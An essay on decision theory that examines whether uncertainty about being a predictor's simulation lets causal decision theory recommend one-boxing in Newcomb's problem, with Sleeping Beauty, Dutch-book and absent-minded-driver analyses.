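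A predictor might deduce your choice from a description of your brain without reproducing your train of thought, just as a mathematician can find the sum of the first million whole numbers without adding them one by one. Whether human deliberation allows such shortcuts is an open question.

### Simulations without experiences

Neal assumes functionalism, the view that what makes something a mental state is what causes it and what it causes. On this view, pain is whatever state results from injury and leads to wincing, complaining and avoiding the cause. Functionalists think a simulation could be conscious because it doesn't matter what the state is made of.

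Someone who rejects functionalism might say that a simulation could match everything you do and feel nothing, just as a simulated storm makes nothing wet. Philosophers call such a being a "zombie". If every simulation is a zombie, your own experiences show that you are the real chooser. Neal thinks that people who hold this view should treat the simulation as they would a forecast based on categories, and take both boxes, though he doesn't argue for this.

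The difficulty with the zombie reply is that the zombie makes it too. It reasons as you do, concludes that it is real because it has experiences, and takes both boxes. The predictor then leaves the real opaque box empty, so the real chooser, who also takes both boxes, gets only $1,000. This doesn't refute the reply, because the real chooser's premise was true and the zombie's was false. But your evidence that you are real has to come from the experiences themselves, since the same reasoning led the zombie to conclude falsely that it was real.

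You would also have to be very confident that functionalism is false for CDT to recommend two-boxing. Let f be your credence that the simulation is conscious, and suppose that if it is, you are equally likely to be the simulation or the real chooser. Your credence that you are the simulation is then f/2. CDT recommends one-boxing when that credence is above 1/1001, so f has to be above 2/1001, or about 0.2%. Someone who is 99% sure that simulations feel nothing should still one-box, provided they care about what the real chooser receives.

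### Simulations that differ from you

Neal concludes from quantum physics that a perfect simulation of a person is impossible even in principle. According to the no-cloning theorem, no procedure can make an exact copy of an unknown quantum state and leave the original undisturbed. If classical physics were true, the predictor could in principle measure the position and velocity of every molecule in your body without disturbing you, then calculate what you would do.

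An imperfect simulation might be good enough if thought doesn't depend on very fine physical details. In 2006, Neal wrote that the simulation might be impossible in principle if quantum effects were crucial to how the brain works. By 2026 he thought it was probably possible in principle to simulate a conscious being quite similar to you, but that for some people the simulation would have a significant chance of choosing differently. Such mismatches make the predictor less accurate, but they don't affect the CDT calculation, because it doesn't depend on what the other chooser decides.

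Differences you could notice threaten the argument more. A crude simulation might never ask whether it was a simulation. If you knew this, you could infer from asking the question that you were real. But if you didn't know it, the simulation argument could cost you money. Suppose the crude simulation assumes it is real, follows CDT and takes both boxes. The predictor therefore leaves the opaque box empty. You then one-box because you think you might be the simulation, and you get nothing.

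The no-cloning theorem doesn't prevent a predictor from copying a chooser that is a computer program. Neal observes that the predictor could duplicate an artificial intelligence exactly, run the duplicate on a faster computer in the same artificial surroundings, and learn its choice before the original chooses. He considers this a different problem from the standard one, which is about what humans should do, and he isn't sure it has the same answer.

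One reason is that it is unclear how many conscious beings there would be. Neal asks whether, if two computers running the same program with the same inputs contain two conscious beings, a single computer that performs every operation twice to correct hardware errors also contains two. He also asks whether, if the two computers contain only one, a barely perceptible difference in some of the colours one copy sees would create a second. If there were only one being, it could not wonder which of the two it was, and the simulation argument would lose its premise that you should give some credence to being the simulated chooser.

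### Being told that you are real

Suppose the predictor tells you, "You are the real chooser." If the simulated chooser hears the same sentence, you have learned nothing about whether you are real. If only the real chooser could have heard it, you know that you are real, and CDT recommends two-boxing.

You may not know what the simulated chooser hears. Let m be the probability that it hears the same message, and suppose that the real chooser is certain to hear it. If you began by thinking that you were equally likely to be either chooser, your credence that you are the simulation falls from one half to

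q = m / (1 + m)

which is above 1/1001 as long as m is above 0.001. To go back to two-boxing, you would have to be more than 99.9% sure that the simulated chooser did not hear the message.

You may be that sure because you know the predictor never lies. In that case the simulated chooser decided without the message, so its decision shows only what you would have done without it. A simulated chooser who follows CDT and cares about the real chooser's winnings would have one-boxed, whether it was unsure which chooser it was or realised from the silence that it was the simulation. The predictor therefore fills the real box. You hear the message, take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000, so his forecast is wrong.

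Carlsmith makes the same point by imagining writing on the wall that tells each chooser whether he is the simulation. To forecast this kind of chooser accurately, a predictor has to give both choosers the same message or none.

### Not knowing whether the predictor has moved

A causal theorist who accepts everything so far may still object that someone who doesn't know whether the predictor has already acted is not facing Newcomb's problem. Bostrom's *The Meta-Newcomb Problem* (2001) describes a case with the same kind of uncertainty but no simulation.

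In Bostrom's case, the predictor may already have acted on a forecast, as in the standard problem, or he may be waiting to see what you choose. If he is waiting, he will put the million in the second box if and only if you take only that box. He moves before you about half the time. With this information alone, CDT recommends one-boxing. One-boxing gains you $999,000 if he is waiting and costs you $1,000 if he has already moved, so the average gain is $499,000, almost the same as in the simulation argument. Few people would call this a solution to Newcomb's problem, since about half the time the predictor responds to your choice instead of predicting it.

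Bostrom then adds a Metapredictor, who has an excellent record of predicting both you and the predictor. The Metapredictor tells you that either you will take both boxes and the predictor will move after you, or you will take one box and the predictor has already moved. A causal decision theorist who expects to take both boxes should believe that the predictor will move after her, which is a reason to take only one. If she expects to take one, she should believe that the contents are already fixed, which is a reason to take both. Bostrom leaves her going back and forth, while someone who doesn't follow CDT takes one box and gets the million.

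She can escape if she is able to randomise. Let p be the probability that she one-boxes, and suppose that she trusts the Metapredictor completely. Her credence that the predictor is waiting is then 1 − p, and the CDT advantage of one-boxing is

999,000 × (1 − p) − 1,000p = 999,000 − 1,000,000p

which is zero at p = 0.999. If she plans to one-box with that probability, CDT gives her no reason to change her plan.

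The simulation argument avoids this instability because Neal assumes that your decision is no evidence about whether you are the simulation. Some predictors would violate this assumption. Suppose the predictor simulates only people who seem undecided to him, and uses statistics for everyone else. If you easily settled on one-boxing, you would conclude that he probably hadn't simulated you, and so that you were probably real. If you were sure enough of that, then according to CDT, you should take both boxes.

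The effect of this uncertainty on the case against CDT matters more than whether the problem still counts as Newcomb's. If Neal is right that near-perfect predictors must simulate people, critics of CDT can no longer appeal to such predictors. But they can use a predictor who relies on categories and is right 80% of the time. You can then be sure that the contents of the boxes are fixed, and EDT and CDT still disagree.

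### Carlsmith's deterministic twins

Carlsmith accepts that CDT recommends one-boxing if you may be the simulation and both choosers care only about what the real one receives, but he denies that this saves CDT in general. In his main counterexample, you are a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself. The authorities make a perfect copy of you, put it far away and give both of you identical inputs. Each of you can send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for yourself.

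CDT recommends taking the thousand, because you gain nothing by sending the million and cannot affect what your twin sends you. Carlsmith finds this advice absurd. The two programs are bound to do the same thing, so if you write a sentence on your whiteboard, the same sentence will appear on your twin's. One of you cannot send the million while the other takes the thousand, so you will either both get a million or both get a thousand.

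CDT's advice is the same even if you are unsure which twin you are. Whichever you are, taking the thousand makes you $1,000 richer, and sending the million makes only the other twin richer. CDT would change its advice if you valued a dollar for your twin more than a thousandth as much as a dollar for yourself, but that depends on what you care about, not who you think you are. In the simulation argument, the uncertainty matters because only one person gets paid and both choosers want that person to do well.

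Carlsmith also considers twins who can tell themselves apart, perhaps because one wears a blue hat and the other a red one, or because the authorities changed one twin's values during the copying. Each twin then knows which one it is. Carlsmith would still cooperate if the two choices were closely enough correlated and the benefit of cooperating were large enough. If he is right, uncertainty about who you are cannot be what makes cooperation rational.

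Carlsmith also doesn't think this uncertainty is what attracts him to one-boxing. He imagines playing many practice rounds with Monopoly money and finding that the opaque box is full whenever he one-boxes and empty whenever he two-boxes. When the real money appeared, he would expect one-boxing to get him the million, without thinking about simulations. He admits, though, that this argument works best when the predictor can anticipate every whim and trick he tries. Such a predictor is also the most likely to need a simulation, so the thought experiment is weaker evidence against Neal than it first appears.

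The twins are a better objection, but only to the claim that self-locating belief can rescue CDT everywhere. They don't undermine the simulation argument when its premises hold. A defender of CDT may also deny that you should cooperate, as Neal does for ordinary Prisoner's Dilemmas. In his example, two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, have each arranged for the other to receive a million dollars. At the last moment, each learns that she can replace that payment with $1,000 for herself. Neal compares this case to the impersonal Newcomb problem because Sue's choice is no better a guide to Alice than to any other embezzler of the same type. That comparison doesn't fit a deterministic twin, whose choice is a perfect guide to yours in particular. To justify defecting against an exact twin, a causal theorist has only the dominance argument.

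### Predictions that match your choice

Cooper and colleagues suggest that you might be unsure whether you are the prediction even when the predictor runs no simulation. Perhaps whether you identify with something should depend only on how it behaves or functions. If so, you should treat a prediction that is certain to match your act like an exact copy of yourself, and give some credence to being "an entity in Newcomb's Demon's mind". Their model treats exact copies, which have the same observations as you, and decision-theoretic copies, which only have to act as you do in all relevant situations, alike. They can therefore apply the approach to a much wider range of predictors.

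Matching behaviour alone seems too weak a test. A slip of paper on which the predictor has written "one box" may be certain to match your choice, but you can be confident that you are not a slip of paper. In Nozick's example, a man may have inherited a gene for both a fatal disease and a scholarly life. If the gene matched people's career choices perfectly, the test would require him to give some credence to being whatever determined whether he had the gene, and CDT might then tell him to take up baseball to avoid the disease. Causal theorists adopted CDT partly to avoid that kind of advice. A stricter test could require the prediction to come from a process that works like your own deliberation. It would exclude the gene and the slip of paper, but also predictors who use statistics.

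The suggestion doesn't help with Carlsmith's selfish twins either. In Cooper and colleagues' model, you serve the original agent's goals whichever part of the world you turn out to be. Suppose you thought you were equally likely to be the original or the process that decides whether the original gets a million dollars. If you wanted the original to have the money whichever you were, cooperating would have an expected value $499,500 higher than defecting under CDT. But Carlsmith's AI system wants money for itself, whichever twin it turns out to be.

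### One decision that settles both

Functional decision theory, defended by Yudkowsky and Soares (2018) and Levinstein and Soares (2020), recommends one-boxing without relying on uncertainty about who you are. Cooper and colleagues contrast this work with the simulation argument. In functional decision theory, you choose as if you were selecting the output of your decision procedure. If the predictor has worked out what that procedure will do, its output settles both the forecast and your act, whereas in the simulation argument your choice settles only one of them.

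Soares says that neither twin in a Prisoner's Dilemma controls the other, because the decision algorithm they share governs them both. If the twins are exact copies in identical surroundings, he thinks that once you know all the physical facts, there is no further fact about which copy is you. You are both of them until they observe something different. If so, it is a mistake to assign a credence of one half to being the simulation, though one-boxing is still the right choice.

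The table compares the three approaches and assumes a perfect simulation. The middle row also assumes equal credence in being either chooser or either twin. The Newcomb column assumes that both choosers care only about the real chooser's winnings.

| How you reason | Gain from one-boxing, Newcomb's problem | Gain from cooperating, selfish twins |
|---|---|---|
| CDT, knowing which one you are | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |
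| CDT, not knowing which one you are | $499,500 | −$1,000 |
| One decision settles both choices | $999,000 | $999,000 |

Functional decision theory thus gives the answer Carlsmith wants in both cases, without needing the twins to care about each other or to be unsure who they are. But it has to explain which outcomes you should consider when you deliberate. Soares says that a causal theorist who imagines defecting while her exact twin cooperates has made a mistake, because that outcome is impossible. The causal theorist can reply that the twins are deterministic, so either mutual cooperation or mutual defection is impossible too, yet Soares wants her to consider both. He therefore needs a reason besides impossibility to exclude the outcome she imagined. The simulation argument doesn't face this problem, because a simulated chooser's decision to one-box is an ordinary cause of the predictor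 filling the box.

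## How likely you are to be the simulation

When the prizes are $1,000,000 and $1,000, CDT recommends one-boxing if your credence in being the simulation exceeds 1/1001, so it hardly matters whether that credence is one half or one tenth. The exact credence matters much more when the prizes are closer in size. Suppose the opaque box contains $2,500 or nothing, and the other box contains $1,000. CDT then recommends one-boxing only if your credence is above 1,000/3,500, or about 0.286. For one kind of predictor who is right 75% of the time, your credence is 1/3 under thirding and 1/4 under halfing, so CDT recommends one-boxing only under thirding.

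Both figures depend on the assumption that you should divide your credence equally among the copies within a world. Elga has argued for that assumption with a thought experiment about a villain on the moon.

### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

In Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable battlestation when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies. The message says that the Force has made a duplicate of him, who is now reading the same message in a replica of the battlestation. If the duplicate doesn't surrender within ten minutes, the Force will torture him. Elga thinks that Dr. Evil should now assign equal probability to being the duplicate and being Dr. Evil, and should therefore surrender.

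This verdict rests on Elga's principle that you should give equal credence to two situations if they belong to the same possible world and feel exactly alike to the people in them. The principle doesn't cover situations in different worlds, so it gives you no reason to take seriously the idea that you are a brain in a vat, unless you already believe that there are brains in vats with experiences like yours.

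His argument concerns a man named Al, whom researchers duplicate overnight. They also toss a coin with a 10% chance of landing Heads, which has no effect on the duplication. Al and the duplicate wake in indistinguishable states, and Elga makes three claims about what Al should then believe:

1. His credence in Heads should be 10%.
2. If he learned that he was Al, his credence in Heads should still be 10%.
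3. If he learned that either the coin landed Heads and he is Al, or it landed Tails and he is the duplicate, his credence in Heads should still be 10%.

HA stands for "Heads, and I am Al", TA for "Tails, and I am Al", and TD for "Tails, and I am the duplicate". The second claim is that P(HA) / (P(HA) + P(TA)) = 0.1, and the third is that P(HA) / (P(HA) + P(TD)) = 0.1. So P(TA) and P(TD) must be equal. Since Tails has a probability of 0.9, each is 0.45. P(HA) is then 0.05, which leaves 0.05 for "Heads, and I am the duplicate". Al is therefore equally likely to be either person.

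Elga defends the third claim by changing the story. The researchers now let only Al wake if the coin lands Heads, and only the duplicate if it lands Tails, while the other stays in a coma. Whoever wakes knows exactly what the third claim supposes Al to have learned. Elga says that this person has no new evidence about the coin, because somebody was going to wake in this state however it landed. It would be a mistake for him to conclude from his memories of being Al that he is Al.

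In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, Weatherson (2005) rejects this step. He distinguishes risk, where you have good reason to assign a particular probability, from uncertainty, where you don't. A spin of a roulette wheel is a risk, while the price of copper in twenty years is uncertain. On his view, Al has no good reason to assign any exact probability to being Al, and this can make the coin's outcome uncertain too.

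Weatherson compares Al to Jane, who knows that Mack picked a horse in a six-horse race by rolling a fair die. Her credence that Mack rolled a two is 1/6, but she knows nothing about the horses, so she has no exact credence that the second horse won. When she hears Mack celebrating a win, she learns that he rolled a two if and only if the second horse won, and her credence that he rolled a two becomes as vague as her credence about the horse. When Al wakes in the coma story, he similarly learns that the coin landed Heads if and only if he is Al. Weatherson says that having no reason to raise or lower his credence in Heads doesn't give Al a reason to keep it at 10%. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2022) also object to the coma story, arguing that Elga's claim about it is justified only if you already accept his principle.

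Weatherson's other main objection is that equal credence can violate countable additivity, the standard rule that the probabilities of a list of exclusive possibilities add up to the probability that one of them is true. If Dr. Evil made infinitely many duplicates of you, you would have to give zero credence to being any particular one of them, yet you would be certain of being one of them. Weatherson also describes a dice game in which a similar problem arises even though infinitely many duplicates are only a possibility with probability zero.

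He would represent your credence by an interval instead of a single number. Symmetry then requires only that your interval for being the original match your interval for being the copy, such as 0.2 to 0.8 for each. This makes little difference to the original simulation argument, because every number in that interval is far above 1/1001. Only an interval that reached almost to zero would leave the choice open. But if the prizes are $2,500 and $1,000, the same interval includes numbers above and below 0.286, so CDT gives no definite advice. The comparisons below require exact credences, so they assume that Elga is right about copies in the same world.

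### A predictor who tosses a coin

Cooper and colleagues describe how a predictor could use simulation to be right 75% of the time. The predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands Heads, he doesn't simulate you, and he fills the opaque box with probability ½. If it lands Tails, he simulates you and fills the box only if the simulated chooser one-boxes. If you are disposed to one-box, the box will be full with probability ½ × ½ + ½ × 1, or 0.75. If you are disposed to two-box, the probability is ½ × ½ + ½ × 0, or 0.25.

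This problem has the same structure as Sleeping Beauty. Heads leads to one choice and Tails leads to two, and when you face the boxes you don't know how the coin landed or which chooser you are. Under Elga's principle, the two choosers in the Tails world deserve equal credence, but the principle doesn't determine how much credence the Tails world itself deserves. Thirders give Tails 2/3, while halfers leave it at 1/2.

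Let B be the prize that may be in the opaque box and K the amount in the other box. The table shows your credence in each situation and how much one-boxing adds to the real chooser's expected winnings compared with two-boxing.

| Your situation | Thirding | Halfing | Gain counted by CDT | Gain counted by EDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, real chooser | 1/3 | 1/2 | −K | −K |
| Tails, real chooser | 1/3 | 1/4 | −K | B − K |
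| Tails, simulated chooser | 1/3 | 1/4 | B | B − K |

After Heads, one-boxing costs K on either theory. After Tails, CDT counts the loss of K if you are real and the gain of B if you are simulated, while EDT counts both whichever you are, because your copy will do the same as you. Multiplying each gain by its credence and adding up the column gives:

- CDT with thirding: (1/3)B − (2/3)K, which is positive when B > 2K
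- CDT with halfing: (1/4)B − (3/4)K, which is positive when B > 3K
- EDT with halfing: (1/2)(B − K) − (1/2)K = (1/2)B − K, which is positive when B > 2K
- EDT with thirding: (2/3)(B − K) − (1/3)K = (2/3)B − K, which is positive when B > 1.5K

Judged in advance, one-boxing raises the chance of a full box from 0.25 to 0.75 but gives up K, so it changes the expected payoff by 0.5B − K. The best advance plan is therefore to one-box when B > 2K and two-box when B < 2K.

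| How you decide | One-box when B is above | B = $2,500, K = $1,000 | B = $1,750, K = $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best advance plan | 2K | One-box | Two-box |
| CDT with thirding | 2K | One-box | Two-box |
| CDT with halfing | 3K | Two-box | Two-box |
| EDT with halfing | 2K | One-box | Two-box |
| EDT with thirding | 1.5K | One-box | One-box |

The mistakes cost money on average. At B = $2,500, a policy of one-boxing earns $1,875 and a policy of two-boxing earns $1,625, so a causal theorist who uses halfing gives up $250. At B = $1,750, one-boxing earns $1,312.50 and two-boxing earns $1,437.50, so an evidential theorist who uses thirding gives up $125.

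A general theorem implies that CDT with thirding matches the best advance plan here, but the match depends on Elga's principle. Suppose you use thirding but think that, if the coin landed Tails, you are only 40% likely to be the simulated chooser. Your credence in being simulated is then 2/3 × 0.4, or about 0.267, and CDT recommends one-boxing only when B is above 2.75K. EDT's advice doesn't change, because it counts the same gain in the Tails world whichever chooser you are. An evidential theorist can therefore accept everything Weatherson says about vague credences within a world and still get an exact threshold.

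### Counting the same link twice

The four thresholds differ only in how much the Tails world counts. Heads and Tails are equally likely, so the advance planner compares a loss of K after Heads with a gain of B − K after Tails, and gives them equal weight. If you rescale each of the four calculations so that Heads contributes −K, they become:

| How you decide | Contribution of Heads | Contribution of Tails |
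|---|---|---|
| CDT with thirding | −K | B − K |
| EDT with halfing | −K | B − K |
| CDT with halfing | −K | ½ × (B − K) |
| EDT with thirding | −K | 2 × (B − K) |

The Tails world contains two choosers whose decisions are correlated. A causal theorist who uses thirding accounts for the second chooser in her credences, by giving the Tails world twice the weight of the Heads world. She then credits her choice with only one chooser's share of what happens there, so her total is right. An evidential theorist who uses halfing also gets the right total, because she weights the worlds equally and credits her choice with everything both choosers do. An evidential theorist who uses thirding counts the second chooser twice. She doubles the weight of the Tails world, and then each of the two choosers there claims the whole B − K, though the predictor pays out only once. A causal theorist who uses halfing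 makes the opposite mistake and doesn't account for the second chooser at all.

The researcher Paul Christiano has made the same complaint using the example of a calculator that gives the wrong answer 1% of the time. You think a mathematical statement is 50% likely to be true, and the calculator returns "true". Christiano thinks you should obviously bet at odds of 99%, and that EDT combined with updating would have you bet at odds of 99.9%, which looks reckless.

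An example with copies of you shows where the extra confidence comes from. Suppose 100 copies each use a calculator to check the same statement, and exactly 99 of the calculators give the right answer. If you see "true", thirding makes the statement 99 times as likely to be true as false, because 99 times as many copies see "true" if it is true. If you are also an evidential theorist, you expect every copy who sees "true" to bet as you do, so 99 of them win if the statement is true and only one loses if it is false. If you care about their total winnings, you act as if the odds were 99 × 99 to 1, or 9,801 to 1. Under halfing, your credence stays at one half, and counting the copies who bet with you gives odds of 99 to 1.

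### Other accuracies and more simulations

Suppose the predictor simulates you with probability s and otherwise fills the box at random. He is right with probability s + (1 − s)/2, or (1 + s)/2, so s = 0.5 gives the 75% predictor. Planning to one-box rather than two-box raises the chance of a full box by s and costs K, so the best advance plan is to one-box when sB > K.

The real chooser always exists, and the expected number of simulated choosers is s. Thirding therefore makes your credence in being simulated s/(1 + s), while halfing makes it s/2. The thresholds are:

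- CDT with thirding: sB/(1 + s) > K/(1 + s), so B > K/s
- CDT with halfing: (s/2)B > (1 − s/2)K, so B > K(2 − s)/s
- EDT with halfing: s(B − K) > (1 − s)K, so B > K/s
- EDT with thirding: 2s(B − K)/(1 + s) > (1 − s)K/(1 + s), so B > K(1 + s)/(2s)

| s | Predictor's accuracy | Advance plan, CDT with thirding, EDT with halfing | CDT with halfing | EDT with thirding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 10K | 19K | 5.5K |
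| 0.5 | 75% | 2K | 3K | 1.5K |
| 0.9 | 95% | 1.11K | 1.22K | 1.06K |
| 1 | 100% | K | K | K |

When the predictor is certain to simulate you, every world contains two choosers, so thirding and halfing give the same credences and all the thresholds agree. When he rarely simulates anyone, CDT with halfing requires almost twice the right prize, and EDT with thirding requires little more than half of it. But with the usual prizes of a million and a thousand, the four combinations disagree only about predictors with an accuracy between about 50.03% and 50.1%, so people can discuss the standard problem at length without having to choose between thirding and halfing.

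The thresholds depend on more than the predictor's accuracy. If the predictor always simulates you but has Neal's careless assistant, who follows instructions only 75% of the time, there are two choosers in every world, and all four combinations recommend one-boxing when B is above 2K. Someone who pairs CDT with halfing would therefore take both boxes at B = $2,500 if the predictor's errors came from a coin, but only one if they came from the assistant, even though the chance of a full box, given your policy, is the same in both cases.

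The number of simulations can also matter. Elga worries about this in the case of Dr. Evil, who could protect himself in advance by filling his battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats, each in the same state as him and due to be tortured if it surrendered. He would then think he was probably one of those brains, and would refuse to surrender. The Philosophy Defense Force could respond with thousands of brains of its own, and Dr. Evil with millions. Elga admits he is uncomfortable with the fate of the Earth depending on "this kind of brain race".

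In Newcomb's problem, a brain race changes the threshold only for combinations that already disagreed with the advance plan. Suppose that after Tails the predictor runs n simulations, picks one at random, and fills the box if that one one-boxes. The threshold stays at 2K for the best advance plan, EDT with halfing, and CDT with thirding. For CDT with thirding, this is because extra simulations make you more likely to be simulated but make each simulation less likely to be picked, and the two effects cancel. The threshold for CDT with halfing rises to (n + 2)K, and the threshold for EDT with thirding falls to K(n + 2)/(n + 1). With 98 simulations, CDT with halfing would not one-box for any prize below 100K, while EDT with thirding would one-box for any prize above about 1.01K.

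### Bets that lose however the coin lands

In a chapter of *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, Briggs (2009) reached the same two pairings by asking who can avoid a sure loss. The chapter also appeared as a paper in 2010. A Dutch book is a set of bets that someone will accept one by one, but that together lose money whatever happens. Many philosophers think that anyone vulnerable to one has irrational beliefs.

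*Beauty and the Bets* (Hitchcock 2004) used a Dutch book to argue that Sleeping Beauty's credence in Heads should be 1/3. A bookmaker offers her one bet on Sunday and another each time she wakes. Briggs added a different pair of bets. In both cases, the bookmaker adds a few cents to each bet so Beauty will accept any bet she would otherwise value at zero.

| Bets | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Hitchcock, on Sunday | −$15 | +$15 |
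| Hitchcock, at each waking | +$10 | −$10 |
| Hitchcock, total | −$5 | −$5 |
| Briggs, on Sunday | +$15 | −$15 |
| Briggs, at each waking | −$20 | +$5 |
| Briggs, total | −$5 | −$5 |

A Dutch book shows nothing about Beauty's beliefs if it works only by deceiving her. Hitchcock therefore has the bookmaker sleep and wake on the same schedule as Beauty, knowing no more than she does about what day it is, so that he offers the same bet at every waking. Briggs rejects a Dutch book that the computer scientist Joseph Halpern proposed against thirders, because it works only if the bookmaker offers the later bet on Monday alone while Beauty expects it on both days. If she knew his plan, she would infer from the offer that it was Monday and turn it down.

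Beauty accepts both Sunday bets because the coin is fair. Whether she loses money depends on how she values the bets she gets on waking. The table leaves out the few extra cents.

| How Beauty decides | Hitchcock's waking bet | Briggs's waking bet |
|---|---|---|
| CDT with thirding | −$3.33 | −$3.33 |
| CDT with halfing | $0 | −$7.50 |
| EDT with halfing | −$5.00 | −$5.00 |
| EDT with thirding | −$10.00 | $0 |

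A causal theorist who uses halfing loses money on Hitchcock's bets. She gives Heads and Tails equal credence and considers only the bet in front of her, so she sees an even gamble for $10. An evidential theorist with the same credences refuses, because she knows that if the coin landed Tails she will take the bet twice and lose $20. Briggs's bets lose money for an evidential theorist who uses thirding. She sees a 2/3 chance of Tails, which would win her $10 in total over the two wakings, and this balances the 1/3 chance of Heads, which would lose her $20.

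Briggs also proved that nobody can make a Dutch book against the other two combinations, given three assumptions: that Beauty bets the same way at every waking she can't tell apart, that accepting a bet tells her nothing about the coin, and that the bet affects nothing but her winnings. Under these assumptions, both combinations accept a bet exactly when

Σ P(W) × N(W) × X(W) > 0

where P(W) is the prior probability of world W, N(W) is the number of wakings in it, and X(W) is what a single bet pays there. In CDT with thirding, N(W) comes from Beauty's credences. In EDT with halfing, it comes from the number of bets she expects to make. EDT with thirding includes N(W) twice, and CDT with halfing leaves it out. To complete the proof, Briggs imagines someone who bets only once in each world, with the stakes multiplied by the number of wakings. She is an ordinary bettor with no uncertainty about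 her location, and an older theorem says that ordinary bettors who update their beliefs in the standard way are safe from Dutch books. Any Dutch book against Beauty could be turned into one against her, so there isn't one against Beauty either.

Beauty could also aim for accurate beliefs instead of money. Let x be her credence in Heads, and let her error at each waking be the squared difference between x and the truth, which is 1 for Heads and 0 for Tails. If she adds the errors at both Tails wakings, her expected error is ½(1 − x)² + ½ × 2x², which is smallest at x = 1/3. If she averages the errors within each world, it is ½(1 − x)² + ½x², which is smallest at x = 1/2. Briggs thinks evidential theorists should prefer the average, and causal theorists should prefer the total because being wrong at one waking doesn't cause Beauty to be wrong at the other.

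### A change in the wallpaper

Briggs finds one advantage for thirding that doesn't depend on decision theory, using a case from Michael Titelbaum. Before Beauty falls asleep, a friend agrees to show her red paper on one of the two days and blue paper on the other, with a die roll deciding the order. Seeing red gives her no information about the coin or the day, but a halfer who sees it must discard the worlds in which she never sees red. Before the experiment, the four combinations of coin result and paper order each had a probability of 1/4. Discarding one of the two Heads combinations leaves one for Heads and two for Tails, so her credence in Heads falls to 1/3, which is the thirder's answer.

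A predictor could do the same with the colour of the wallpaper. Suppose he randomly makes the real room red or blue, and after Tails gives the simulated room the other colour. If you see red walls, halfing puts your credence in being simulated at 1/3, and the threshold for CDT with halfing drops from 3K to 2K. EDT with halfing may do worse, because if you think a chooser in a blue room would do what you do in a red one, you give the Tails world a credence of 2/3 and also count both choosers' effects, which lowers your threshold from 2K to 1.5K.

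Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists*, constructs a variant of Sleeping Beauty in which evidential theorists face a sure loss whether they use halfing or thirding. His argument requires that a choice can be evidence about what you would do with different but symmetric information. This is plausible, since few people would expect the colour of the walls to affect how many boxes they take. Briggs's proof still holds for choosers with identical information, but evidential theorists can't rely on halfing to protect them in every case. Thirding gives the same answer with or without the coloured paper, which Briggs counts as a modest point in favour of CDT.

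### Whether credences should answer to the plan

An evidential theorist might keep thirding and accept the mismatch. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) supports this response, arguing that the mismatch would discredit thirding only if the purpose of having credences were to produce choices that look best in advance, and that there is little reason to believe this.

The first part of the defence concerns commitment. If Beauty can bind herself on Sunday, she has no evidence from waking yet and knows that Briggs's two bets together lose $5. Under EDT, she should commit to taking only the first. If she can't bind herself, she will later wake up believing that the coin probably landed Tails, and the second bet will look good to her. The essay's author sees no inconsistency in this. Under EDT, she should choose the best act available at the time, and Beauty's options and evidence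 differ between the two occasions. Similarly, an evidential theorist who uses thirding would pay up to $125 beforehand to bind herself to two-boxing at B = $1,750, but would one-box if she faced the boxes unbound.

A causal theorist can hardly object to that pattern, since CDT recommends committing to one-boxing in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, but two-boxing if you haven't committed. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, a blog post, likewise denies that being open to a Dutch book makes Beauty irrational, at least if she is a halfer. But anyone who can't commit still takes the loss. Over a thousand rounds at B = $1,750, an evidential theorist who used thirding should expect to finish $125,000 behind someone who two-boxed every time. The defence only explains why she might still think each choice was right, given what she believed when she made it.

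The second part of the defence is more persuasive, because it concerns belief alone. If you should use halfing when you accept EDT and thirding when you accept CDT, someone undecided between the two theories has to adjust her credence in a coin toss to match her confidence in each. The essay calls this "bizarrely ad hoc", since how a coin landed has nothing to do with whether rational choice is about causes or evidence. Briggs accepts that this mixes practical and theoretical standards, but replies that the usual arguments that credences should obey the laws of probability also appeal to bets and preferences.

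Whether EDT agrees with the best advance plan also depends on what you care about. The thresholds so far assume that a simulated chooser wants the real one to do well. Suppose instead that you care only about your own winnings, so your choice doesn't matter to you if you are the simulation. Under EDT with thirding, the value of one-boxing is then (1/3)(B − K) − (1/3)K, which is positive when B is above 2K, the same threshold as the best advance plan. With halfing, the value is (1/4)(B − K) − (1/2)K, which is positive only when B is above 3K. If credences had to be chosen to make EDT agree with the plan, an evidential theorist who stopped caring about the real chooser would have to raise her credence in Tails from 1/2 to 2/3, though she had learned nothing about the coin.

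## Why CDT with thirding supports the best advance plan

For the predictor who tosses a coin, CDT with thirding recommended one-boxing for exactly the prizes that made one-boxing the best advance plan. A 1997 theorem explains the match. It covers every problem in which the prediction depends on you only through exact copies of you, who have your evidence and follow your policy. Two economists proved it while studying forgetfulness, and their central example has no predictor.

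### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997) describes a man in a bar planning his drive home. The first highway exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (payoff 4), and if he passes both he will spend the night at a motel (payoff 1). The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed another.

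Suppose first that he can't randomise. He must plan either to leave at every exit, which is worth 0, or to continue at every exit, which is worth 1, so he plans to continue. When he reaches an exit, however, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, so leaving now looks worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2. He now wants to leave, though his preferences haven't changed and he always knew that he would reach an exit. If he had planned to leave, he would also want to change his plan, because he could infer that this was the first exit and would want to continue.

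A driver who can randomise does better. If he continues with probability p at each exit, the plan is worth

4 × p(1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p²

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

He is sure to reach the first exit and reaches the second with probability 2/3, so thirding gives him a credence of 3/5 in being at the first and 2/5 in being at the second. Under CDT he evaluates only what he does at this exit, and assumes that he will follow his plan at any other:

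- leaving: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5
- continuing: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

Continuing and leaving have equal expected payoffs when p = 2/3, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. They are equal only at that value, because the advantage of continuing over leaving is (4 − 6p)/(1 + p), which is positive when p is below 2/3 and negative when p is above it.

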